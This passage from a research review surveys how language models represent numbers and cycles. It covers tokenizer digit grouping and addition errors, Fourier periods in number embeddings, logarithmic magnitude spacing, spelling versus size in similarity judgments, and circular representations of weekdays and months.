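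Sirovatka and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for grouping digits from the right in Arcee Trinity, whose largest model has 400 billion parameters. Their first version used a single search pattern, which could take minutes on a document with a very long run of digits. The replacement works in three steps. It caps each run at 510 digits, splits off the leading one or two digits where necessary, and divides the rest into threes. Both versions split numbers of up to 510 digits identically, so they could switch methods without retraining the model.

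Adding commas is an indirect test, because the models had learned from text in which the tokenizer grouped digits from the left. Singh and Strouse say that the ideal experiment would train the same model on the same data with different number tokenizers. Meister (2026) came close in *TokEval*, with models of 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. Models whose tokenizers came closer to splitting numbers into groups of three from the right tended to predict program code better but score worse on a test of English grammar. The grammar result probably reflects the algorithm that built the vocabulary, because five tokenizers built with an alternative to byte-pair encoding all split numbers into single digits, and their models had some of the best grammar scores. Neither result concerns addition, so the evidence that grouping from the right helps with addition still comes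 mainly from the experiments with commas.

### An error rate that repeats every three digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested later models on much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 additions of two random numbers and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model that worked without a calculator or code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One was a carrying error, in which the model carried a 1 when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. The other was misalignment, in which the model added the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right.

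Bie and colleagues count a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum obtained after shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679,011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer that begins 567900 counts as misaligned. An answer that repeats one of the two numbers does not count. A random answer would count as misaligned only about 0.002 per cent of the time.

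Most of GPT-5's errors were misalignments, in which it shifted a number by one or more places. It was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a 60-digit number into twenty groups of three digits, but a 61-digit number ends with a token for a single digit. Bie and colleagues applied Fourier analysis to the rate of misalignment at each length and found a peak at period 3 for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. They found no such peak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, which appear to use one token per digit. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one.

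The evidence about Claude's tokenizer is indirect. Anthropic's token counter adds one token for every three digits, which suggests that the tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three, but the count would be the same whether the grouping started from the left or the right.

The short token at the end of the number is a more likely cause of this pattern than the problem that Singh and Strouse identified. That problem does not explain the pattern by itself, because the sum of two random numbers of the same length is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whatever that length is.

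The period of three is good evidence that the tokenizer influences where misalignment errors occur, but it doesn't show that groups of three cause them. The models with single-digit tokens made more of these errors overall, and Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help, though less so when the groups are uneven. A 60-digit number takes 60 single-digit tokens but only 20 three-digit tokens, which leaves fewer positions to confuse. However, the models also differ in size, training data and much else, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) cites controlled experiments that favoured single digits for arithmetic. Which scheme produces the fewest errors is therefore unsettled.

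### Why long sums produce periods of 2, 5 and 10

The tokenizer can also affect the number embeddings themselves. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers with 300 million parameters from scratch on two addition tasks. In one, the numbers had up to nine digits, so most took two or three tokens. The other used all of the roughly 500,000 pairs of numbers whose sum was at most 999, so both numbers and the answer were single tokens. The networks went through these pairs about 1,000 times. For each task, they used the optimizers Muon and AdamW with two random seeds.

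On the nine-digit task, both optimizers produced embeddings with sharp Fourier spikes, and linear probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. On the three-digit task, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With Muon, the peaks fell at periods unrelated to these divisors. With AdamW, one network suddenly began to solve unseen sums after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens, while the other never did.

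The explanation lies in what the network has to predict for each token of the answer. Take 412735 + 250918 = 663653, with the tokens 412|735, 250|918 and 663|653. The last groups add up to 1,653, so the network has to output 653 and carry 1. The first groups then give 412 + 250 + 1 = 663. In general, if aᵢ and bᵢ are groups in the same place and γᵢ is the carry into that place, either 0 or 1, the answer's group is

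cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000.

Adding the groups 735 and 918 gives 1,653, and removing 1,000 leaves 653. This doesn't change the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, because all three divide 1,000, but it changes the remainder after division by 3 from 0 to 2. The network can therefore work out the answer's remainder for any divisor of 1,000 from the remainders of the two groups and the carry into them, without knowing whether their sum reached 1,000. For example, 735 and 918 end in 5 and 8, so with no carry into them, the answer ends in 3. If the ten digits are arranged in a circle, adding 8 is the same rotation whether or not the sum reaches 1,000. These networks also use the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so learning to predict the answers directly shapes the number embeddings.

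No sum in the three-digit task exceeds 999, so the training examples would be identical under plain addition, addition modulo 1,000 or addition modulo 1,111. Nothing in them favours a circle whose period divides 1,000, so whether the model learns one depends on the optimizer and the seed.

This derivation shows which periods are convenient, but it does not single out 2, 5 and 10, because 4, 8 and 25 also divide 1,000. It also assumes that corresponding groups of digits have the same place value. When the tokenizer counts from the left, that is guaranteed only if the lengths of the numbers leave the same remainder when divided by three. For example, if both numbers and the answer have seven digits, the last tokens are single digits and the network adds them modulo 10, which again favours periods of 2, 5 and 10.

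The two tasks differ in the size of the numbers as well as in the tokens, so Fu and colleagues also compared two tokenizers on the same task, six-digit addition. The spikes and the readable remainders appeared with tokens of up to three digits, but not with tokens of up to six digits, where most numbers were single tokens. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters. However, the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each occurs far less often in training, which could also make structure harder to learn.

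### What the numerals fix and what the tokenizer fixes

Cutting decimal numbers into aligned groups of k digits turns addition into sums modulo 10ᵏ. Since 10ᵏ is always divisible by 2, 5 and 10, changing from groups of three to groups of four would keep the periods of 2, 5 and 10. In base twelve, groups of three would give sums modulo 1,728, which is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 but not by 5 or 10. Divisibility makes a period possible but doesn't guarantee it, as Fu and colleagues found no readable remainders in base 16.

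Levy and Geva's probes showed that models trained on ordinary text also have decimal structure under very different tokenizers, those of Mistral and Llama 3. Fu and colleagues tested seven pretrained models on numbers up to 999,999, using the middle-layer activation at a number's last token to predict its remainder after division. For division by 10, κ was at least 98 per cent in every model, including GPT-2, which has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999. For division by 7, κ was close to zero. The models also combine information from different tokens. Llama 3 splits 21645 into 216|45, so the remainder after division by 1,000, which is 645, depends on both tokens, yet κ for that divisor was 92.1 per cent in Llama 3 8B.

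Ordinary text can produce the periods of 2, 5 and 10 even when each number is a single token, so these periods come mainly from the numeral system and how people use it. The tokenizer affects where a model can represent them. With one token per digit, there are only ten number embeddings, too few to show a wave that repeats every ten numbers, so any such pattern for longer numbers has to form in later layers. In a network trained only on addition, the tokenizer can also determine whether the periods appear. The rise and fall of errors every three digits depends even more directly on how engineers choose to group digits. Grouping the same numerals in fours should make the pattern repeat every four digits.

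### Giving the model a number's value

Some researchers have tried to give the model a number's size directly. Chetverina proposes marking each group of digits with its magnitude, so that 1234567 becomes 1m 234k 567. Even when groups are counted from the right, the first token, 1, could mean one thousand or one million until the model processes later tokens. The added letter would remove this ambiguity, but the proposal has no experimental results yet. An earlier scheme, xVal, uses a single token for any number and gives it a vector that varies continuously with the value. Chetverina points out that this loses the exact digits, making xVal unsuitable for exact arithmetic.

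Dutulescu and colleagues keep the digits and put an extra token in front of each number, with a vector that a small network computes from the number. When the model is writing a number, it doesn't have that number yet, so it must predict the vector from its current activation. Training the model for both reading and writing numbers takes two passes per example, which doubles the compute.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on arithmetic, comparison and conversion tasks, using numbers of up to seven digits and one token per digit. Adding an extra token raised the share of exactly correct answers from 68.7 per cent to 72.4 per cent in the better of two versions. This is a modest gain in a small model, and they leave tests on large pretrained models to future work.

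Their extra token also depends on base ten. In the version that scored 72.4 per cent, the small network processes the number's decimal digits in sequence and also takes the digit count as input. If people wrote numbers in base twelve, this design would need a new encoder, while xVal's vector for a given quantity could stay the same.

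## Numbers as strings and as quantities

Schemes such as xVal give a model the size of a number directly, but ordinary language models receive only text, in which a number is both a string of digits and a quantity. Numbers that are similar as quantities may not be similar as strings. For example, 499 is closer in value to 500 than to 599, but it shares its last two digits with 599 and no digits with 500.

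The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. For 499 and 500 it is 3, and for 499 and 599 it is 1. These values depend on the base. In base eight, the same three numbers are written 763, 764 and 1127, so the first two are one edit apart and the first and third are four edits apart, although the numerical differences are still one and a hundred. An arrangement of numbers by edit distance would therefore reflect the numeral system, but an arrangement by size need not.

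### Ratings that mix spelling and size

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The prompt did not specify what kind of similarity it meant. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from edit distance and from a logarithmic distance,

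d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to each number so that zero has a logarithm. If x is the smaller number, this is simply 1 − x/y, so only the ratio matters. The numbers 1 and 2 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. The distance is 0.002 for 499 and 500, and 0.17 for 499 and 599.

The table shows the share of variation in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the six models. In two conditions, the prompt wrapped each number in int( ) or str( ), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or a string.

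| Prompt | Both distances | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int( ) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str( ) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The separate shares add up to more than the combined one because numbers of similar size often begin with the same digits. For plain numbers, adding edit distance to logarithmic distance raised the share explained by about 12 percentage points. The labels shifted the balance in the expected direction, but neither label removed the other component. Edit distance mattered even for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which have a single token for each of these numbers.

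Marjieh and colleagues also wrote the numbers in bases 4 and 8 and told three of the models which base they were using. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share explained by edit distance alone rose from 0.11 in base 10 to 0.37 in base 4, while the share for logarithmic distance fell from 0.78 to 0.34. The changes for GPT-4o were smaller but in the same direction. This is probably because a model can compare digits in any notation but has to interpret unfamiliar numerals to judge their size. Numeral length may also explain part of the rise for edit distance. Numerals in this range have up to five digits in base 4, and the edit distance between a short numeral and a long one also reflects their difference in size.

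The researchers trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the prompt, a size probe to predict logarithmic distance and a string probe to predict edit distance. The size probe's output had a correlation of 0.92 with logarithmic distance. The string probe was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance, and less specific, because its output also had a correlation of 0.53 with logarithmic distance. The activations therefore contain both kinds of information, but size is easier to read from them.

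Spelling may also affect practical choices. In one of their examples, a model must choose a test tube with a concentration of about 785 parts per million, and the options are 685 and 791. The right answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On such problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 37 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11 per cent and GPT-4o 0.02 per cent. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47, 19 and 0.4 per cent. The wrong option always had the more similar spelling, so the errors could come from a bias towards similar digits or from guessing, which would produce errors half the time.

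Spelling has more influence in text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that software can find similar passages. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on random integers and decimals. In 19, vector similarity followed edit distance, counted in characters or tokens, more closely than numerical distance. Two widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Larger and newer models did no better overall. The result does not carry over directly to models that generate text, because developers train embedding models to match related texts, and the size of a number may rarely matter for that.

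### Evidence for logarithmic spacing

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for this spacing in six models. Their prompts repeated a pattern such as 12=12, 95=95, 1010=1010, 1004= and they recorded the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They projected the activations onto the first principal component, took the average position gᵢ of each group, and fitted the gaps between neighbouring groups with

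gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ ≈ α βⁱ.

If the positions were proportional to the numbers, each gap would be ten times the one before, and β would be 10. With logarithmic spacing, all gaps are equal and β is 1. The fitted values ran from 0.54 to 1.33, so the spacing was much closer to logarithmic than to proportional. In five of the models, the numbers were also in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was only 0.41, so its β means little.

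The compression largely disappeared when AlQuabeh and colleagues used a projection fitted to predict the numbers themselves. Such a projection favours directions in which the points are spaced like the numbers. Principal components are better evidence because they are computed without the numbers' values. The success of the linear probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) is compatible with logarithmic spacing, because they predicted the logarithm of each number rather than the number itself.

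A more serious problem is that numeral length could produce the same pattern. Numbers in the groups around 100, 1,000 and 10,000 average about 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 digits, so a model that encoded only length would also space the groups evenly. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings with matching token counts. In Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, the first component also ordered these strings well, with a correlation of 0.89, and their order mostly reflects length. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation was only 0.11. Length may therefore explain part of the pattern in some models.

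Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the contributions of size and length separately. Weber's law is the psychological finding that the smallest difference people notice between two quantities grows in proportion to the quantities. Logarithmic spacing would produce this pattern. The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and an untuned Llama served as comparisons. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers in five sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs.

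In all 16 later layers of both main models, differences between the numbers' logarithms fitted these distances better than differences between the numbers themselves. At Llama's best layers, the logarithmic model explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation and the linear model 14 to 32 per cent. In an analysis that included both log size and digit count, log size accounted for 55 to 63 per cent and digit count for 8 to 15 per cent.

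This is good evidence that length is not the main cause, but it is little evidence about the digits themselves. The 26 values were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Only 5 and 15 share a last digit other than zero, so this design could hardly detect whether the models place numbers such as 37 and 47 near each other. Cacioli planned to test for repeating patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly. They fitted well, so the test was not run.

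### How one vector can hold both

An activation with thousands of dimensions has room for several arrangements of the same numbers. As an illustration, suppose that a model stores log n along one direction, stretched by a factor k, and puts each of the three digits on its own circle, like the digit circles described earlier. Let c be the straight-line distance between neighbouring digits on a circle. From 499 to 500, all three digits move one step, since 9 is next to 0. From 499 to 599, only the hundreds digit moves. The squared distances are then approximately

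499 and 500: 3c²

499 and 599: c² + 0.033k².

If k is small compared with c, 499 is closer to 599 than to 500, as it is in edit distance. If k is more than about eight times c, 499 is closer to 500. The match with edit distance is imperfect, because changing a 4 to a 5 or to a 9 counts as one edit, although on the circle 9 is five steps from 4 and 5 is only one. A probe for size can find the first direction and probes for digits can find the circles, so researchers using different methods can find different structures in the same vectors.

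*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a similar combination for real activations. Its formula represents a number as a generalised helix, which combines one straight direction with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Position along the straight direction is linear in the number rather than in its logarithm. The period of 100 was chosen partly because people count in tens, so it should be interpreted with some caution.

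Other evidence points to separate directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the numbers 1 to 9 in several models. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction for size was almost perpendicular (88.8 degrees) to the direction separating odd from even numbers. Digits and number words occupied different regions but were in the same order within each.

How a number is written can also change the line of sizes itself. The jump that Cacioli found between numbers on opposite sides of 10 explained 5 to 27 per cent of the variation beyond log distance, depending on the model. The jump appears even in Llama 3, which has one token for 9 and one for 10, so it does not require a change in the number of tokens. Temperatures showed no such jump at the boundary between cold and hot. An approximately logarithmic line can therefore still show the effects of base ten at 10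 and 100.

### Why small numbers may get more room

The spacing between those marks does not depend on base ten, because switching from base-ten to base-twelve logarithms multiplies every distance by the same constant and leaves the shape unchanged. A more plausible source of the spacing is that people write small numbers far more often than large ones.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show why frequency could have this effect. Imagine that a model places each number n at a position φ(n) on a line of fixed length and reads positions with a fixed amount of noise. The wider the gap φ′(n) around a number, the easier it is to tell from its neighbours, but widening one gap narrows others. If each number matters in proportion to its frequency p(n), the best arrangement maximises

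Σ p(n) log φ′(n), with Σ φ′(n) = 1.

The solution is φ′(n) = p(n), so every number gets room in proportion to its frequency. The position of n is then the sum of the frequencies up to n. If frequency falls as 1/n, this sum grows like

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ log n + constant.

This calculation does not use the numeral system. Real frequencies fall somewhat more slowly. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million web documents and fitted a curve in which the frequency of n is proportional to n^−0.77. On that curve, a number ten times as large appears about one-sixth as often.

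With this exponent, the ideal position grows roughly like n to the power 0.23, and the gap from 100 to 1,000 should be nearly three times the gap from 1 to 10. The spacing in Cacioli's models was closer to purely logarithmic. Frequency can explain why large numbers are crowded together, but this simple calculation does not accurately predict how much. Wu and colleagues caution that the calculation describes an ideal arrangement, not what models do. In their audit of 17 models, the activity of some neurons peaked for numbers in the middle of the range instead of rising or falling steadily with size.

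Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability and found that the distances between the nouns followed their meanings, not how common they were. Frequency alone therefore does not order common tokens, and any effect it has on numbers would have to come through what the model learns about them.

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up study of the same values, found that the more common a number was, the more its activation varied from sentence to sentence, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. In people and animals, the spread grows in proportion to the quantity, but in these models it fell slightly as the quantity increased. The models thus share the spacing of human number perception but not its pattern of noise. The correlation only modestly supports the frequency account, because the common numbers are also the small ones.

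Frequency also depends partly on convention. The counts that Fu and colleagues analysed combine a smooth decline as numbers get larger with the base-ten pattern described earlier. In base twelve that pattern would shift, but people would probably still mention two things more often than two hundred. If the smooth decline produces the logarithmic spacing, the spacing should remain. The evidence so far is correlational, as Cacioli acknowledges. A direct test would be to train a model on text in which large numbers were as common as small ones and check whether the spacing became more even.

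### From encoded sizes to stated answers

Logarithmic spacing does not guarantee that a model can compare numbers. When Cacioli asked which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time and Mistral 74.8 per cent. Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio between the numbers, as logarithmic spacing would suggest, but Mistral's did not. The untuned Llama had equally clear spacing but scored 50 per cent, because it could not follow the instruction. Llama and Mistral were both near chance on durations and physical distances, although these too had logarithmic spacing. Those questions mixed units, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes.

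Mistral answered only 50 per cent of plain digit comparisons correctly. Cacioli suggests that the model's tuning did not connect the number sizes it encoded to its answers. However, in the same paper's intervention experiment, both models answered at least 97 per cent of digit comparisons correctly before any intervention, so Mistral's failure probably depended on the form of the question.

To test whether the models use the direction that encodes size, Cacioli added it to their activations during the harder comparisons. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, the effect was hardly larger than that of a random direction, even though the logarithmic pattern was strongest there. Later layers may still use size in a way that a change along a single direction does not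 affect.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, compared how models rank numbers internally with the rankings they state. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", which mix two notations. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, while linear probes on their activations identified the larger number in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models' own answers were always right.

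Another probe recovered the numbers' sizes with a median error of 2.3 per cent on these artificial questions and 19 per cent on scientific papers. The encoding depended partly on notation. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa, but a probe trained on both did well.

The comparison between probes and answers is somewhat uneven because the probes learned from many labelled examples, while the models saw only one, in the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always gave the second number, whatever its value. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent. Much of the gap therefore came from the models not having learned to answer this kind of question. Also training the activations to support the probe during fine-tuning raised the average to 95 per cent, though Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse.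 GPT-4.1, a more capable model, answered 94 per cent correctly without fine-tuning.

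## Days of the week and months of the year

The days of the week and the months of the year repeat in a cycle, unlike numbers, which keep increasing. Language models represent each cycle as a circle, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles in 2024 using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar directions from the autoencoders, then rebuilt each activation from one group at a time. In some groups, the weekdays or months lay in order around a circle, although the method used no information about the calendar. They also scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on whether the points formed a shape that could not be split into simpler parts, such as two independent quantities or alternatives that never occur together. The weekdays ranked 9th and the months 28th.

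The researchers then asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2, which has circular representations of both weekdays and months, did about as well as guessing.

To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circles, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the starting day or month, moved its point on the circle to the position of another day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all the prompts. If the point for Monday in "Two days from Monday" moves to Thursday's position, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers, this affected the scores of the two answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The effect disappeared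 around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the end of the prompt. When the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended on the point's angle.

The circle is therefore enough for the model to identify the day the question starts from. The experiment does not show whether the model normally relies on the circle alone, or how it does the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* attributes the addition to base-ten arithmetic.

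### From word counts to a circle

Karkada and colleagues explain the circles by how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i in a corpus, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other. For unrelated words, P(i, j) is simply P(i)P(j). Their measure of association is

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))).

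M(i, j) is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than by chance. Methods such as word2vec choose word vectors whose dot products approximately match M. A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The values of M(i, j) for the twelve months therefore determine the shape their vectors form.

In English Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, are about as closely associated as June and August. Distance wraps around the year, so December is one month from January. If c(d) is the association between months d apart, where d runs from 0 to 6, then each row in a table of associations between months is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

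Tables of this kind have waves as their principal components. Number the months m = 1 to 12 and give each the value cos(30° × m), a wave that completes one cycle in a year. Multiplying the table by this list gives each month a weighted sum of all twelve values. The two neighbours of month m contribute c(1) times

cos(30°(m + 1)) + cos(30°(m − 1)) = 2 cos 30° × cos(30° m).

This is 1.73 times the value of month m itself, whichever month it is. The pairs of months two, three, four and five places away also contribute fixed multiples of that value. The table therefore stretches the whole wave without changing its shape, by the factor

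λ₁ = c(0) + 2c(1) cos 30° + 2c(2) cos 60° + … + 2c(5) cos 150° + c(6) cos 180°.

Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector of the table. The larger its factor, the more the word vectors vary in the corresponding direction. The sine wave has the same factor because it is the cosine wave shifted by three months, and no month has a special position.

As an example, suppose that the association halves with each month of distance, from c(0) = 1 to c(6) = 1/64. (Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline of this general form fits the real counts well, except for a month paired with itself.) Then

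λ₁ = 1 + 0.866 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.063 − 0.054 − 0.016 ≈ 1.98.

The waves that complete two, three, four and five cycles a year have factors of 0.98, 0.61, 0.42 and 0.36, and the wave that changes sign every month has a factor of 0.33. Slower waves have larger factors because neighbouring months have the strongest association and similar values on a slow wave. A constant list has a factor of 2.95, but it shifts every month equally, so subtracting the months' average removes it.

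The first two principal components are therefore the yearly cosine and sine, and month m has the coordinates

r cos(30° m) and r sin(30° m), with r = √(2λ₁/12) ≈ 0.575.

January is at 30 degrees, February at 60 and December at 360, one step before January. The two waves have the same amplitude, so the twelve points form a circle rather than an ellipse.

In this example, the circle accounts for 44 per cent of the variation among the months, and the two half-yearly waves for another 22 per cent. These waves bend the circle up and down twice on the way round, like the rim of a saddle, so the points do not lie flat. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) had already noticed in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B bend in a third dimension, which a flat plot hides.

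Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with word vectors computed from Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Both were close to the prediction, as were vectors for the 365 dates of the year, which they obtained by treating phrases such as "January 1" as single words. Only May lay off the circle, both in the word vectors and in Gemma's activations for the bare word, because "may" is also a verb. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded in Gemma's later layers. The proof covers only word vectors, so the explanation for full language models relies on the similarity between Gemma's activations and the predicted curves.

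### A circle without the months' own counts

The months still form a circle without data on how often one month appears near another. Karkada and colleagues describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. In practice, they replaced each month-month count with the value expected by chance and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the altered table of counts. They left out May when they found the principal components.

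Their explanation is that a large part of the vocabulary is seasonal. Suppose that each word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ, so that its frequency at time t is

P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. Two words then occur together more often if their peaks are close, and their association depends only on the interval between the peaks. The symmetry that produced the circle of months now holds for "ski", "beach" and every other seasonal word. In a table for 25,000 words, changing the 144 entries that pair one month with another hardly affects the largest waves.

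The circle remains despite the altered entries only if the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words. In the theory, vectors with one dimension per word would reproduce those entries, and the circle would be lost. Having fewer dimensions forces the vectors to keep the broad pattern, which the seasonal words still contain.

Karkada and colleagues restored the order of the months using ten strongly seasonal words, but could not do so using the number words from "one" to "seventeen". They chose the seasonal words by their similarity to the months' vectors, which favoured this result. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error as more were added, but more slowly.

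### When overlapping concepts help each other

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies why a network might arrange the months in a circle when it could in principle give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so one concept affects how the network processes another. Researchers usually treat this interference as noise that the network has to suppress.

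Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on passages from Wikipedia. Its input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. The network compressed this list into 1,000 numbers and then tried to restore it. With xⱼ equal to 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is absent, the restored value for word i is

max(0, |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words, wᵢ is the vector of word i and bᵢ is a constant. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of "December" raises the value for "Christmas". This helps when both are in the passage. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, because they pull from every side of the circle, and the network does not add "Christmas" by mistake.

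The months formed a circle both in the original word lists and in the vectors the network learned, but the circle faded as the network was given more dimensions. In a simpler test with twelve artificial concepts whose correlations ran in a cycle, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the concepts in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each a separate direction. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, also favours arrangements in which the vectors of related words reinforce each other. Large language models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so it is plausible that they keep the circles for the same reason, though the experiments used much simpler networks.

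Circles can also form without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, with every pair of numbers equally common. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it needed their sines and cosines to compute the answer. A circle of weekdays could come from how often the words occur together, from the usefulness of circles in calculation, or from both. GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the arithmetic, which suggests that its circles come from word co-occurrence.

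### The calendar and the year

The derivation from word counts uses only the intervals between names, so it would give a circle for any repeating series in which people mention neighbouring names close together, whether or not the series matches a cycle in nature.

The seasons repeat, so words for weather, crops and animals could fall into a yearly order without any calendar. The week has no such natural cycle behind it. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the circle of weekdays to text in which "Monday" occurs more often with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than with other days. Words such as "weekend" or "church" may carry information about the day, as "ski" does about the month, but their links to particular days are also conventions. Karkada and colleagues ran their removal test on months, not on weekdays. If the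 weekday circle also survived the test, that would show how far the convention extends through the vocabulary.

Other conventions do not affect an ideal circle. Its symmetry gives no month or day a special position, so it would look the same if the year began in March, or whether the week began on Sunday or Monday.

Modell and colleagues found that individual dates, which test the shape of the year more finely than months do, form a bent loop in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. Every date in their test contained the name of a month, which weakens the evidence, because a date's position could come from the circle of months.

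Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared the circle with other shapes, including lines, half-circles and separate clusters. They gave models short passages with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and looked for a projection of the activations in which the distances between dates matched each shape. They scored the fit on dates left out of the fitting:

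S = Σ (distance found − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)².

The model's representations of calendar dates fitted a circle. Comparing several shapes is fairer than fitting only a circle, because every shape gets the same labels and the same chance to fit. However, the shapes' scores were often close, and the best shape could change with the question that followed the passage. For example, a model asked who was born in spring may need a different arrangement from one asked who took the bus first. Disturbing the part of the activation that contained the shape made answers worse, while equal disturbances elsewhere had little effect.

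### Seven points or a continuous ring

Dates name 365 positions on the yearly loop, but the week has only seven named days. Engels and colleagues observed that activations clustered at seven points on a circle, with none between neighbouring days. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early on" before a day moved its activation towards the previous day, and adding "very late on" moved it towards the next. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

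Modell and colleagues make the difference between separate days and continuous time precise. If each value of a concept corresponds to one position, and nearby values to nearby positions, then the representation has the same basic form as the concept. Seven separate days should give seven separate points, and continuous time within a repeating week should give an unbroken loop. Researchers cannot tell which form a representation has by drawing a smooth curve through seven points.

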